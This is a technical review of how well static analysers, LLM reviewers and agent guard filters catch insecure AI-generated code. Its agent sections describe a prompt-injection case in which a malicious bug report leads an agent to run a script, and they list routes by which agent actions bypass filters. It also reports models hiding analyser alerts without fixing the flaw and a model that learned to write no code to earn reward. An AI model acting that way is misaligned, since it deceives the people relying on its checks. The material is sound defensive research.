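To find out whether alerts predict real weaknesses, Lunghi and colleagues needed a measure of security that did not come from an analyser. They chose three sets of Python tasks that each had one:

- *SecEvalPlus* has 140 short tasks aimed at the weaknesses in the CWE Top 25. A program counts as secure if it passes a set of security tests.
- *BaxBench* asks for the server behind a web application. The researchers used 84 tasks that fit in one file, started each application and attacked it. An application counts as insecure if any exploit succeeds.
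- *RiskyPy* has 73 tasks. A language model judges whether each program works and whether an attacker could exploit it.

Two software engineers independently labelled 50 RiskyPy programs to check the judge. They agreed on only 33, mainly because one was much stricter. The judge agreed with one engineer on 37 and the other on 36, so it seems about as reliable as either of them. However, small differences in RiskyPy results mean little when engineers disagree this often about what is secure.

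Three models wrote the programs: two from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The table shows DeepSeek's results over three runs, counting only programs that worked. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Flagged and insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
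| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 215 | 12 | 9 | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 68 | 57 | 22 | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 96 | 189 | 90 | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers raised almost no alerts. Recall was only slightly higher for the Qwen models, at 5.3% and 5.6%, so even repairing every flagged program perfectly would have left more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged.

On BaxBench, the alerts did not help identify which DeepSeek applications an attacker could break into. Exploits worked on 38.6% of the flagged applications, compared with 46 of the 109 without an alert (42%) and 41.0% of all working applications. A reviewer who could check only some of the applications would have done slightly better picking them at random than choosing flagged ones.

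RiskyPy's recall is high, but the analysers also flagged 99 of the 115 secure programs, so a filter that blocked every flagged program would have blocked 86% of the secure ones. The absence of an alert was more informative, since only 6 of the 22 unflagged programs were insecure.

### Why the benchmark decides the result

RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution. High recall is therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected, much as in Meta's check of the ICD, which used prompts drawn from code the ICD had already flagged. The selection also helps explain the false alarms, because tasks that involve parsing XML or running a system command lead both careful and careless programmers to use functions that the rules flag.

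SecEvalPlus has the opposite bias. Many of the weaknesses it includes, like the invoice function that never checks who owns the invoice, have no recognisable pattern in the code, so tuning a pattern-matching rule would not help it find them.

On BaxBench, Semgrep often flags a setting that the task requires. The specification says each server must listen on `0.0.0.0`, meaning every network interface, because the tests run outside the server's container and could not reach it otherwise. Semgrep has a rule against this address because it may expose the server to people who should not have access.

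One way to compare the benchmarks is to divide precision by the share of all working programs that are insecure:

lift = precision ÷ share of programs that are insecure

A lift of 1 means that an alert gives the operator no information. For DeepSeek, the lift was 1.21 on SecEvalPlus (from only 12 flagged programs), 0.94 on BaxBench and 1.05 on RiskyPy. Recall ranged from 4% to 94% across these benchmarks, so a vendor could report almost any recall by choosing the tasks, even though the lift would stay low.

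These figures are a rough measure because they are calculated per program. If a tool flags one line of a program that is insecure because of a different line, the study still counts the alert as correct.

An analyser can do much better when its rules are fitted to the test. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs, with one false alarm and two misses. It ran 41 rules, 12 of them written for particular scenarios in earlier benchmarks. Researchers had already inspected the rules by hand and reported two errors for correction. One of the misses was a program that allocated memory and used it without checking that the allocation had succeeded. A company whose assistant writes a narrow range of code could do the same, but it would first need to write and check rules for its own code.

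### Analyser verdicts against expert labels

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human judgement on a much larger scale, using 1,080 Python programs. The programs came from 108 tasks, each designed around one weakness from the CWE Top 25. GPT-4o wrote each program, then criticised and improved it. One trained reviewer labelled all the programs and another checked a tenth of them, with near-perfect agreement.

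| Verdict | Share of programs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 39% | – | – |
| Semgrep | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 20% | 34% | 67% |
| Both tools flag the program | Not given | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep's total is almost exactly right, but only because it missed roughly 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 200 secure ones, so the errors cancel out. The total is a good estimate of how often GPT-4o writes insecure code, but Semgrep's results for individual programs are a poor basis for deciding which ones to ship. Many published benchmarks report only the total.

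Semgrep and CodeQL both did better than chance here, with lifts of about 1.3 and 1.7. Blocking only when both agree would raise precision to 76% but would miss 70% of the vulnerable programs. The true precision could be higher in all three cases, because the reviewers looked only for the weakness each task was designed around, so an alert about another real flaw might have been counted as a false positive.

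Both tools missed a subtle flaw in one program. The program used a regular expression that was meant to allow redirects only to `example.com`, so that nobody could use the site to send visitors to a malicious page. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may still get through, because a browser treats the part before the `@` as a username and goes to `evil.com`. A rule that looks for a missing check would not flag this, because the code has a check in the right place.

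#### Two analysers, two sets of findings

Analysers also disagree with each other. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues ran CodeQL and Amazon's CodeGuru on four models' answers to CyberSecEval's written requests. For three of the models, though, the two tools flagged answers at rates within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

The findings behind those rates were quite different. CodeQL's most common finding was CWE-563, a value that the program stores but never uses, which is untidy but rarely dangerous. CodeGuru mostly reported weak cryptography, command injection and files that a program might never close. It covered 11 of the weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous, and CodeQL covered 4.

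Liu and colleagues concluded that CodeGuru was the better tool, but they had also used it to train their own model, and they supported their claims about errors with individual examples instead of a labelled sample. Those examples are less clear-cut than the paper suggests. CodeGuru correctly flagged a use of SHA-1, an outdated hash function, that CodeQL missed, but the request had specified SHA-1. In another program, CodeGuru flagged a file that might stay open. The program kept that file open as a lock to stop a second copy of itself from starting. The alert was partly right, because the program also left the file open needlessly when it failed to get the lock, but a model that closed the file in every case would have released the lock and broken the program.

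### Clean code that fails when it runs

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tried to exploit programs that had passed static analysis. They started with 1,355 Python programs from three security datasets. Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701, leaving 654 unflagged.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, then read each clean program and looked up possible weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue. It proposed 394 weaknesses in 235 programs. A second agent, using the same model, wrote an attack for each one and ran it in a container without network access. The researchers repeated both stages five times and accepted a result only if at least three runs agreed. The second agent confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 programs (12.7% of the clean set). Including partial successes, the total is 95 programs (14.5%).

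This rate does not apply to ordinary coding assistants. RedCode, a collection of risky programs for testing agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, and a dataset of deliberately vulnerable code supplied 12. SecurityEval, whose tasks most resemble real requests, had 37 candidates and supplied only the other 2 confirmed weaknesses.

The method must also have missed some weaknesses, because it tested only those the model had flagged. It may have counted false ones too, because the model checked its own reports and no person reviewed the results. The model confirmed all 29 of its reports of weak random numbers, but the "exploit" often just shows that the program uses an ordinary random number generator, which matters for a password-reset code but not for a dice game. The most frequently confirmed weakness, with 27 cases, was uncontrolled use of resources such as memory, which is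 usually less serious than code injection. The model flagged possible code injection in several programs but never confirmed it.

The types of weakness missed are more useful to know than the miss rate. Neither analyser reported CWE-916, the weakness that remains when a developer replaces MD5 with SHA-256 for storing passwords, in any of the 1,355 programs, yet the agent confirmed it in nine cases. The agent also confirmed six missing permission checks, a weakness that neither tool reported in any program. Bandit does have a rule for path traversal, in which an attacker's input makes a program open the wrong file. It reported this weakness elsewhere but missed seven confirmed cases.

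Running attacks is also slow. Static analysis of all 1,355 programs took 77 seconds, while the two agents needed almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens, or about 1.2 million tokens for each program with a confirmed weakness. Running many containers at once would shorten the time, but an operator would still want to reserve these tests for code that handles money, passwords or untrusted files.

### Sending the alert back to the model

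A filter that finds a weakness can ask the model to fix it. Most earlier systems waited for a complete program, scanned it and requested a new version, sometimes many times. Lunghi and colleagues tried intervening while the model was still writing. Their main method, Steering, works like this:

1. The software runs Semgrep each time the model finishes a line, provided that the unfinished program is valid Python.
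2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. It adds the alert to the end of the user's message, with a recommended fix. The prompt tells the model to ignore the recommendation if it clashes with what the task requires.
4. The model continues from the deletion. If the same alert returns, the model starts the program again, in case an early decision such as the choice of library caused the problem. It gets at most five rollbacks.

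A second method, Comment, inserts the analyser's message into the program as a comment worded as the model's promise to avoid the issue. The researchers compared these with three existing methods. FDSP gives the model Bandit's report on a finished program and asks for several possible repairs. PromSec uses Bandit to score rewritten versions, but doesn't show the model the report. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own work without an analyser.

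DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy were the best in the study:

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× | 9.6× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× | 5.4× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× | 18.0× |
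| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1× | 23.3× |

Steering made many more programs secure, but about one in seven of DeepSeek's programs stopped working. Self-Refine did nearly as well without an analyser, so much of the improvement may come from prompting the model again about security. Steering used less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine, but running Semgrep after every line increased DeepSeek's usual time per program from two seconds to about 19.

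The recommended fixes may also explain some of the improvement. GPT-5.2 wrote one for each rule before the experiment. The Comment method passed on only Semgrep's own message, and DeepSeek did worse with it than with no guidance. This suggests that the fixes helped, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure from 34.7% to 30.6% for the larger model and from 31.5% to 28.8% for the smaller one. Both drops could be due to chance, but the share of working programs, whether secure or not, fell much more, from 82.6% to 62.6% for the larger model.

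#### Which alerts a model can act on

Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering, and a few of those caused most of the interruptions. Each cell below shows how many cases the model fixed, then how many it broke, out of the total.

| What the rule flags | Typical fix | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | Use a safer parser | 30 / 2 of 99 | 9 / 6 of 99 |
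| `eval`, which runs text as code | Write a proper parser | 21 / 0 of 33 | 2 / 23 of 63 |
| `pickle` | Change the file format | 7 / 2 of 12 | 3 / 6 of 14 |
| A command run through the system shell | Pass the arguments as a list | 4 / 5 of 45 | 1 / 3 of 48 |
| A server listening on `0.0.0.0` | None that suits the task | 0 / 18 of 78 | 0 / 13 of 82 |

Changing the XML parser takes a line or two, and it was the only fix that helped more than one model. Replacing `eval` in a calculator requires writing code that parses and evaluates arithmetic, which DeepSeek could do and the Qwen models mostly could not. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than the 14-billion one, so size alone does not explain the difference.

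*Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of repeated repair. Repeated attempts tended to help when the report gave a specific location and the change stayed near it. Vague reports led to changes across several files, and later attempts had to undo the damage. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, is optimistic about local repairs because most of the fixes in PatchDB, a collection of real security patches, are one or two lines long. But a short patch in a mature program may depend on safe functions elsewhere in the project, and a newly generated program often lacks such functions.

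*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes an experiment with CodeQL in which the raw alerts helped every model. A stronger model's explanations of the alerts mainly helped models that were good at following instructions, and on realistic tasks the explanations did not consistently help more than the raw alerts.

#### A setting the models should have kept

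In 83 cases in BaxBench, Semgrep wrongly flagged the address `0.0.0.0` in an application that would have worked without guidance. The models removed the address in 79 of these cases, even though the specification required it and the prompt included an instruction to put the task first. They typically replaced it with an address that accepts connections only from the same machine, so clients outside the container could not reach the server.

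With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that both worked and resisted the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the researchers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this apparent improvement in security came largely from servers that accepted no outside connections, which an exploit can't reach. FDSP did even worse, with only 2.4% of its DeepSeek applications working at all.

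The table of fixes understates this damage because the researchers put a case under "did nothing" if the original program was already secure, even when feeding back the alert then broke it. The table therefore lists only 18 broken DeepSeek cases under the `0.0.0.0` rule, although 45 fewer applications worked over the same three runs.

Another rule flags programs that fetch a user-supplied web address, which many RiskyPy tasks required. DeepSeek kept this behaviour in 53% of those cases despite the alerts. Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring the model either to fix each alert or to explain why the specification needs the flagged code. Nobody has yet shown that models would choose well, and a model that can get past a filter by explaining its code may do so even when the alert is correct.

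Scanning unfinished code also causes false alarms. Livshits points out that a program that has not yet cleaned a visitor's input may do so a few lines later. *SecReason* (2026) describes a gentler intervention that leaves the draft in place, inserts the warning with the offending snippet and a suggested fix, and asks the model to keep the program's functionality. It limits how often each rule can interrupt, since rewritten code can trigger the same rule again.

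### When the alert disappears and the weakness stays

A model can satisfy a rule without making the program secure. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases that Steering interrupted on RiskyPy, depending on the model, the program worked and the alert was gone, but the judge still considered the program insecure. Some of these programs had a different weakness that no rule had flagged, so the share in which the model only disguised the original flaw is probably lower.

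The effect on test scores is much larger. Without guidance, only 10.0% of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs worked and had no alerts. Steering raised that to 57.1%, a gain of 47 percentage points, but the gain was 12 points when measured by the independent judge. Four of the methods that used an analyser significantly increased the number of working programs without alerts for all three models. In only two of those 12 comparisons was there also a significant security gain according to the judge.

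The review *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the same problem in other work. One group found that relying on static analysers alone overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the outputs counted as secure did not work. The review also found a repair system that was described in its paper's abstract as causing no loss of functionality, although a table in the same paper showed a loss.

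Training against an analyser can go wrong in the same way. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for code without alerts, it learned that writing no code was always safe. They changed the reward so that secure code earned full marks and a refusal without code earned 0.8. Their tests of an older training method, SafeCoder, show that a score based only on alerts can mislead. SafeCoder raised one model's share of secure answers from 39.6% to 97.9% on a benchmark that CodeQL grades, but the same model's score fell from 48% to 20% on a benchmark that also requires the program to work.

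### Blocking, warning and automatic repair

An operator has to decide rule by rule what an alert should do, and blocking makes sense only where the alert is nearly always right for that product. A rule against hashing passwords with MD5 might qualify in a login service, but a rule against binding to `0.0.0.0` would not in a product that deploys servers in containers. Blocking on every alert could remove most of the secure code too, as it would have in RiskyPy.

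Warnings do less damage because a developer can ignore them. But developers can learn to ignore all of them, which is a familiar problem with static analysers. An editor could reduce this problem by showing only warnings from rules that the company's developers usually act on. When there are no warnings, the editor should say "No known pattern found" rather than show a green tick, which would be wrong most of the time for programs from something like SecEvalPlus.

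Automatic repair needs the most preparation, since a model tends to obey an alert that a person would dismiss. The evidence supports a few precautions:

- Remove alerts that conflict with the specification or the deployment before the model sees them. Telling the model to use its judgement was not enough.
- Begin with rules whose fix is small, such as the XML parser, and add harder ones only after testing them with the model in use.
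- Run the program's ordinary tests after each repair, along with a security test that does not depend on the analyser that raised the alert.
- Keep the original version and limit the number of attempts, so that a failed repair ends with a warning to the developer and not with broken code.

Feeding the alert back suits the customer search because the fix is local, an ordinary test can confirm that the search still returns the right customers, and a security test can enter a quotation mark followed by a database command. The method doesn't suit a missing permission check, because there will be no alert to feed back.

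### A language model as reviewer

Language models can look for weaknesses that nobody has written a rule for. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested this on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind more than 40% of websites. Each plugin had one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. They gave six models access to the full source code, more than 350,000 lines in one case, and told them not to search the internet. Each model reviewed every plugin three times with each of five prompts.

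| Known vulnerability | Semgrep | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal in FormGent | Missed | All six found it at least once |
| SQL injection in Popup Builder Block | Missed | Found, more reliably by the commercial models |
| Remote code execution in W3 Total Cache | Missed | Found, more reliably by the self-hosted models |
| Stored cross-site scripting in Responsive Lightbox | Missed | No model found it in 90 attempts |

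Semgrep ran with three free rule sets, including one for WordPress. It reported 19 other issues but none of the four known ones, and it reported nothing for the plugin with the SQL injection. More specialised rules might have done better.

The comparison somewhat favors the models because Semgrep had one attempt at each plugin, while a vulnerability counted as found if it appeared in any of 90 reviews. Some prompts also included the type of vulnerability to look for. A single review found the known vulnerability 63% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, and 35% with Qwen 3.5, the weakest. Four plugins are also too few for a general ranking, and stronger models have appeared since.

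#### Why the models missed one

The Responsive Lightbox plugin cleans a visitor's text so that it cannot contain a script, then changes the cleaned text with a regular expression, which makes an attack possible again. The researchers read the reasoning of models that had examined the right lines. These models stopped at the cleaning function and concluded that the code was safe. The attack also depends on a setting that is off by default, so some models may have skipped that part of the plugin.

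This failure limits what repeated reviews can achieve. If each review had a 50% chance of finding a vulnerability and the reviews were independent, three of them would miss it only one time in eight:

chance of missing it = (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance per review and *k* the number of reviews

But all 90 reviews missed this vulnerability, even though they used models from about five developers and prompts of widely varying quality. Repeating a review helps only with vulnerabilities that a model finds some of the time, so it doesn't help when every model makes the same error.

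Repeating runs is still worthwhile, because the two Qwen models gave the same result in all three runs for only half of the prompt-plugin combinations. Gemini was consistent for 95% of them, but that figure includes the many vulnerabilities it missed every time.

#### What a review costs

The 360 reviews took 32 hours of computing time, or a little over five minutes each. That is too slow for a filter that runs while a developer waits, but acceptable for a check run before a release.

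The larger burden is the time people spend reviewing the reports. The models reported more than 1,600 issues. By Neef and colleagues' counts, about 167 of these, roughly one in ten, were the known vulnerabilities. The researchers did not have time to check the rest, so the precision could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%, though they suspected that many of the other reports were wrong. Somebody would have to read all 48 issues listed in one report by Claude.

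Asking for one type of vulnerability generally produced fewer issues and found the known one more often than asking for every type. A real reviewer doesn't know the type in advance but could ask about each common one in turn, which would take several reviews. The redirect that let visitors through to `evil.com` supports this approach. GPT-4o had repeatedly offered that code as secure, but it found and fixed the flaw when Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned the risk of open redirects.

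Letting a model review its own work is less dependable. Self-Refine raised the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that both worked and were secure by 11 percentage points. It made no difference to the smaller Qwen model and lowered the larger Qwen model's share by 9 points, although that fall was not statistically significant. Livshits describes an earlier study in which GPT-4o, asked to repair its own C programs, often added vulnerabilities to code that had been safe.

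Livshits has a more basic objection to using one language model to check another. The most valuable vulnerabilities tend to appear only under unusual chains of conditions. A defender with a fixed budget can explore only a few of these chains, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. An automated reviewer may therefore find nothing because it hasn't checked the right conditions. Livshits would prefer hard constraints during generation, such as having the system insert a bounds check before every array access.

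The argument is a good reason not to treat a clean review as proof of security, but a weaker reason to skip reviews, because static rules have the same problem and found less in the WordPress plugins. When the risk justifies the extra work, an operator can make the reviewer's reports easier to check by asking for a test that demonstrates each vulnerability and running it in a container, as Pourleyli and colleagues did. A successful test gives the developer something concrete to fix, though a failed one doesn't prove the report wrong. Livshits also warns that next year's models may find vulnerabilities that today's miss, so important code needs another review when better models arrive.

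## Filters inside coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands with its developer's privileges, so a filter that waits for the finished answer may act too late. In *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the open guard classifier Llama Guard 3 reduced the share of harmful execution requests that agents carried out from 67.4% with no defence to 42.7%. LlamaFirewall, Meta's framework for protecting agents, has a more impressive published result, but for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads), not insecure code.

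### From one answer to many steps

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add customer search to a website. The agent reads the project's README and a bug report, changes several files, installs a package, runs the tests and tries again when they fail.

Most of the text in a coding agent's session comes from files and tools, and strangers may have written some of it. Wu and colleagues describe how a malicious bug report could lead an agent investigating a failed build to download and run a script. A filter that checked only the developer's request would not scan the report.

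The code also arrives in pieces. The agent might add this line in one edit:

`query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"`

and this line in the next:

`cursor.execute(query)`

Neither edit contains the whole flaw. A filter that scans the complete file after each edit checks both lines, but it still needs a rule that can trace `query` from one to the other.

Many developers confine agents to a sandbox because an agent may run code before anyone reads it, but *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* points out that a sandbox will still run insecure code because the code is valid. For example, a query vulnerable to injection can run safely in the sandbox and do its damage later, on the live website. Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is secure. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) cites SusVibes, an evaluation of coding agents on real software tasks, in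 which working code often still contained vulnerabilities.

### How LlamaFirewall assigns its scanners

LlamaFirewall runs different scanners on different parts of a session, which Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* sets out:

| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | User messages and untrusted text, such as web pages | Jailbreaks and injected instructions |
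| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning | Signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal |
| CodeShield | Code the agent writes | Known insecure patterns |
| Custom scanners | Inputs, plans or outputs | Whatever the operator's regular expression or prompt describes |

Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* shows how the operator lists the scanners to run on messages from each role, such as user or assistant. Each scan returns a decision to allow or block, a reason and a score. The agent's software then has to act on the decision. If it only records "block" and continues, LlamaFirewall monitors the agent without stopping anything.

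AlignmentCheck can read a whole session at once, because an agent may drift from its task over several steps that each look harmless. It needs a key for Together, an outside service, so an operator with confidential code would have to decide whether the agent's reasoning may be sent outside the company.

Meta's tutorial assigns CodeShield to assistant messages and scans two of them, each written like a chatbot's answer with an introductory sentence and a block of Python. The first contains a function that calculates a damped sine wave, and CodeShield allows it with a score of 0 and the reason "default". The second contains a function that hashes a password with MD5. CodeShield blocks it with a score of 1 and lists its findings as the reason.

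A coding agent often sends code as an argument to a file-writing tool, so the operator has to extract the code and pass it to the scanner. A mistake in this step could be hard to notice, because the scanner would report no problems in code it never received. In *guardscope*, a study of which agent actions a filter gets to check, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) guard against this mistake. Before each measurement, they attempt an action that the filter must refuse, and they continue only if it does. An operator could do the same with the MD5 function.

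LlamaFirewall also leaves some dangers uncovered. When it was released, Chennabasappa and colleagues described malicious code execution and unsafe tool use as areas it might cover later. A command that deletes the developer's files contains no insecure coding pattern, so LlamaFirewall would need AlignmentCheck or a custom rule to stop it.

#### What the attack figures measure

LlamaFirewall's best-known result comes from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers try to hijack an agent through the data it reads. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.75% with it. According to Luna Dong's summary of the paper, this drop came from PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together. The summary lists CodeShield's accuracy separately.

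The tenfold drop therefore doesn't show how many injectable queries would get through when an honest developer asks for a customer search. Preventing hijackings might stop an attacker from making the agent write insecure code, but AgentDojo doesn't measure that.

*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%, but Chennabasappa and colleagues call the tool experimental.

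### Llama Guard and messages from tools

Meta's prompt templates for Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 have only two roles, User and Agent. Neither role fits a message from a tool, such as a web page, a bug report or the output of a command.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared detectors of malicious prompts, but left Llama Guard 3 out of the test on InjecAgent, a dataset of 1,054 attacks hidden in tool responses, because the model's format couldn't represent them. On attacks hidden in ordinary text, such as emails, Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%, compared with 97.4% of openly harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts.

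Llama Guard's hazard categories don't include injected instructions, so its low figure mostly reflects what Meta trained it to find. PromptGuard 2, which Meta designed for injections, caught only 37.3%, though it wrongly flagged just 0.4% of harmless prompts. That is far less protection than the AgentDojo result might suggest, but that test used different attacks and added AlignmentCheck.

An operator could paste a tool's output into the User slot, but Llama Guard could not then reliably distinguish the developer's words from a stranger's. An attack in a bug report could appear in the logs as the developer's own message. Meta's documentation does not describe this use, so operators would need to test it first.

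#### What S14 can still judge

The agent's own actions do fit the format. Before the agent runs a program, the operator can put the code in the Agent slot, after the developer's request, and check it against S14, the category for code interpreter abuse. This input resembles the synthetic examples Meta used to train the classifier on S14. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 describes S14 as a category for text-only tool calls.

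Used this way, S14 could catch a program that tries to break out of its container, even if the instruction came from a poisoned README that Llama Guard never received. But the classifier can classify only the text it is given, so if the agent's action is `python build.py`, the operator would also have to supply the contents of `build.py`.

False alarms matter more in an agent because one session involves many checks. On Meta's test of interpreter abuse, Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 12.5% of the safe examples, according to Meta's model card. If *f* is the false positive rate for each step, *n* the number of harmless steps, and the errors are independent:

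chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

In a 40-step session, a false positive rate of 1% per step would interrupt about a third of harmless sessions, and a rate of 12.5% would interrupt nearly all of them. Everyday commands are probably easier to judge than the borderline cases Meta favoured as safe examples, but a rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may still be too high for an agent.

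Some newer guard models suit agents better because they evaluate the task together with a record of the agent's steps. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* describes several of these models, along with tests of whether they can detect risks that develop over many steps.

#### A classifier compared with written instructions

Wu and colleagues tested six language models on RedCode, whose harmful execution tasks fall into 27 categories. Llama Guard 3 reduced the attack success rate by about 37% in relative terms. The researchers' own method, SkillShield, uses no classifier. It adds security instructions, written in advance from known attacks, to the agent's system prompt. This reduced the attack success rate by almost as much, to 43.6%.

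SkillShield worked much better when its instructions covered only the category of attack being tested, reducing the attack success rate to 14.5%. However, an operator seldom knows which attack to expect. Across 731 descriptions of ordinary software tasks, the agents refused an average of 0.14% on safety grounds, though the researchers didn't check whether the agents still completed the tasks.

Instructions protect a system only while the model follows them. SkillShield, which relies on instructions, gave weaker protection against harmful execution when attackers gave the model a persona to play. A separate filter can block an action whatever the agent decides, so combining it with instructions could be useful. *AgentGuard* (2026) also relies on instructions, which it derives from past sessions in which coding agents went wrong. Like SkillShield, it has no mechanism to enforce them while the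 agent runs.

### When to scan the code

An operator can scan code at several moments, and each involves a different compromise:

| Scanning point | What the filter can read | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each line | The unfinished program | Flaws that depend on later code | High, as Lunghi and colleagues found with Semgrep |
| At each file write | The edit, or the whole file if the operator supplies it | Flaws that span several files | Usually a fraction of a second with CodeShield |
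| Before a command runs | The command and its arguments | Code inside a script that the command starts | Short for fixed rules, longer if a person must approve |
| At commit | All the changes and the rest of the project | Harm from code that has already run | Minutes may be acceptable |

A filter can easily catch MD5 hashing when the agent writes the file, while the agent can still fix it with little work. Checking the customer search requires at least the complete file, and possibly the whole project. A program that steals credentials has to be stopped before it runs, so a commit check doesn't protect against it.

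*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* describes how to make these checks with hooks, which are programs that run automatically before or after an agent's tool calls. A hook that runs before a call can prevent the action, while one that runs afterwards can examine the result, though some results, such as a stolen password, can't be undone. The article explains how to connect the two tools but doesn't test how much they catch together.

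#### Actions that bypass the filter

A hook is useful only if the agent's actions pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 routes by which an agent can act and worked out which ones each type of filter can check. They then replayed 15 fixed actions, covering four of the routes, and used a kernel sensor to confirm what happened. They used no language model, so each run repeated the same actions.

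A filter built into the agent's software, combined with one on its network traffic, checked all seven calls to tool servers but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes, reading credentials and opening network connections directly. ActPlane, a filter in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but missed one network message and all seven tool calls.

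Together, the two approaches would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not test the combination. The kernel filter can't replace CodeShield because it can detect that an agent opened `customers.py` but not what code the agent wrote there. A commit check is a useful backstop because it scans every committed file, however the agent created it.

Toyoda and colleagues list LlamaFirewall among the filters that run inside the agent's software, but they relied on its documentation and did not run it. Their results measure only whether an action reached a filter, not whether the filter's decision was correct.

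### Tools that pause or block risky commands

*HOL Guard* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a free, open-source program that pauses risky actions by coding agents and asks the user for permission. It works with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and several other agents, and a typical check takes less than 50 milliseconds. By default, it asks about access to secrets and about destructive or encoded commands, but only warns about outgoing network connections and package scripts. Stricter settings interrupt more often.

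HOL Guard analyses the structure of a command, including any commands nested inside it, so rewording alone should not defeat every check. However, attackers can read its rules, and Pogorelec's article gives no detection or false positive rate. The package has more than 552,000 downloads, but its makers don't know how many people keep it switched on because it collects no usage data by default. Pogorelec suggests reading a week of its local log to see whether the interruptions are worthwhile. The log can't show whether an agent's code is secure, because HOL Guard checks what the agent does, and a query vulnerable to injection can sit in a file without triggering a check.

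Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) measured blocking and false alarms in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*. Their system, ActiveSecHarness, uses fixed rules to check details such as where a file path really leads and which address a program will contact. They compared it with simpler text patterns and a language-model judge on 252 test cases, 120 of them harmless.

| Filter | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Median time per decision |
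|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | – |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 98.3% | 142.3 ms |
| ActiveSecHarness rules | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |

The perfect score on attacks means little because the judge blocked almost everything. It also had only 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about stronger judges.

The rules may do less well elsewhere, since the same researchers designed the system and the tests. The 100% block rate they report is from after an audit of the first results. They found no false alarms in 120 harmless cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, nearly two in three harmless 40-step sessions would be interrupted.

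Hegelich and colleagues also tested 12 five-step attacks. An idealised filter that checked each action separately missed four. A cruder system that restricted the agent after it read untrusted text blocked 10 of 12 harmless sessions. ActiveSecHarness labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or sensitive, and keeps the labels attached as the data moves between files. If one agent copies a password into a shared file and another agent reads it, the system stops the second agent from sending anything over the network. ActiveSecHarness blocked all 12 attacks and none of the harmless sessions.

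The design also includes a pipeline to check and repair the code that agents write, but these tests measured only the blocking of actions. They don't show how often the pipeline would find a query vulnerable to injection.
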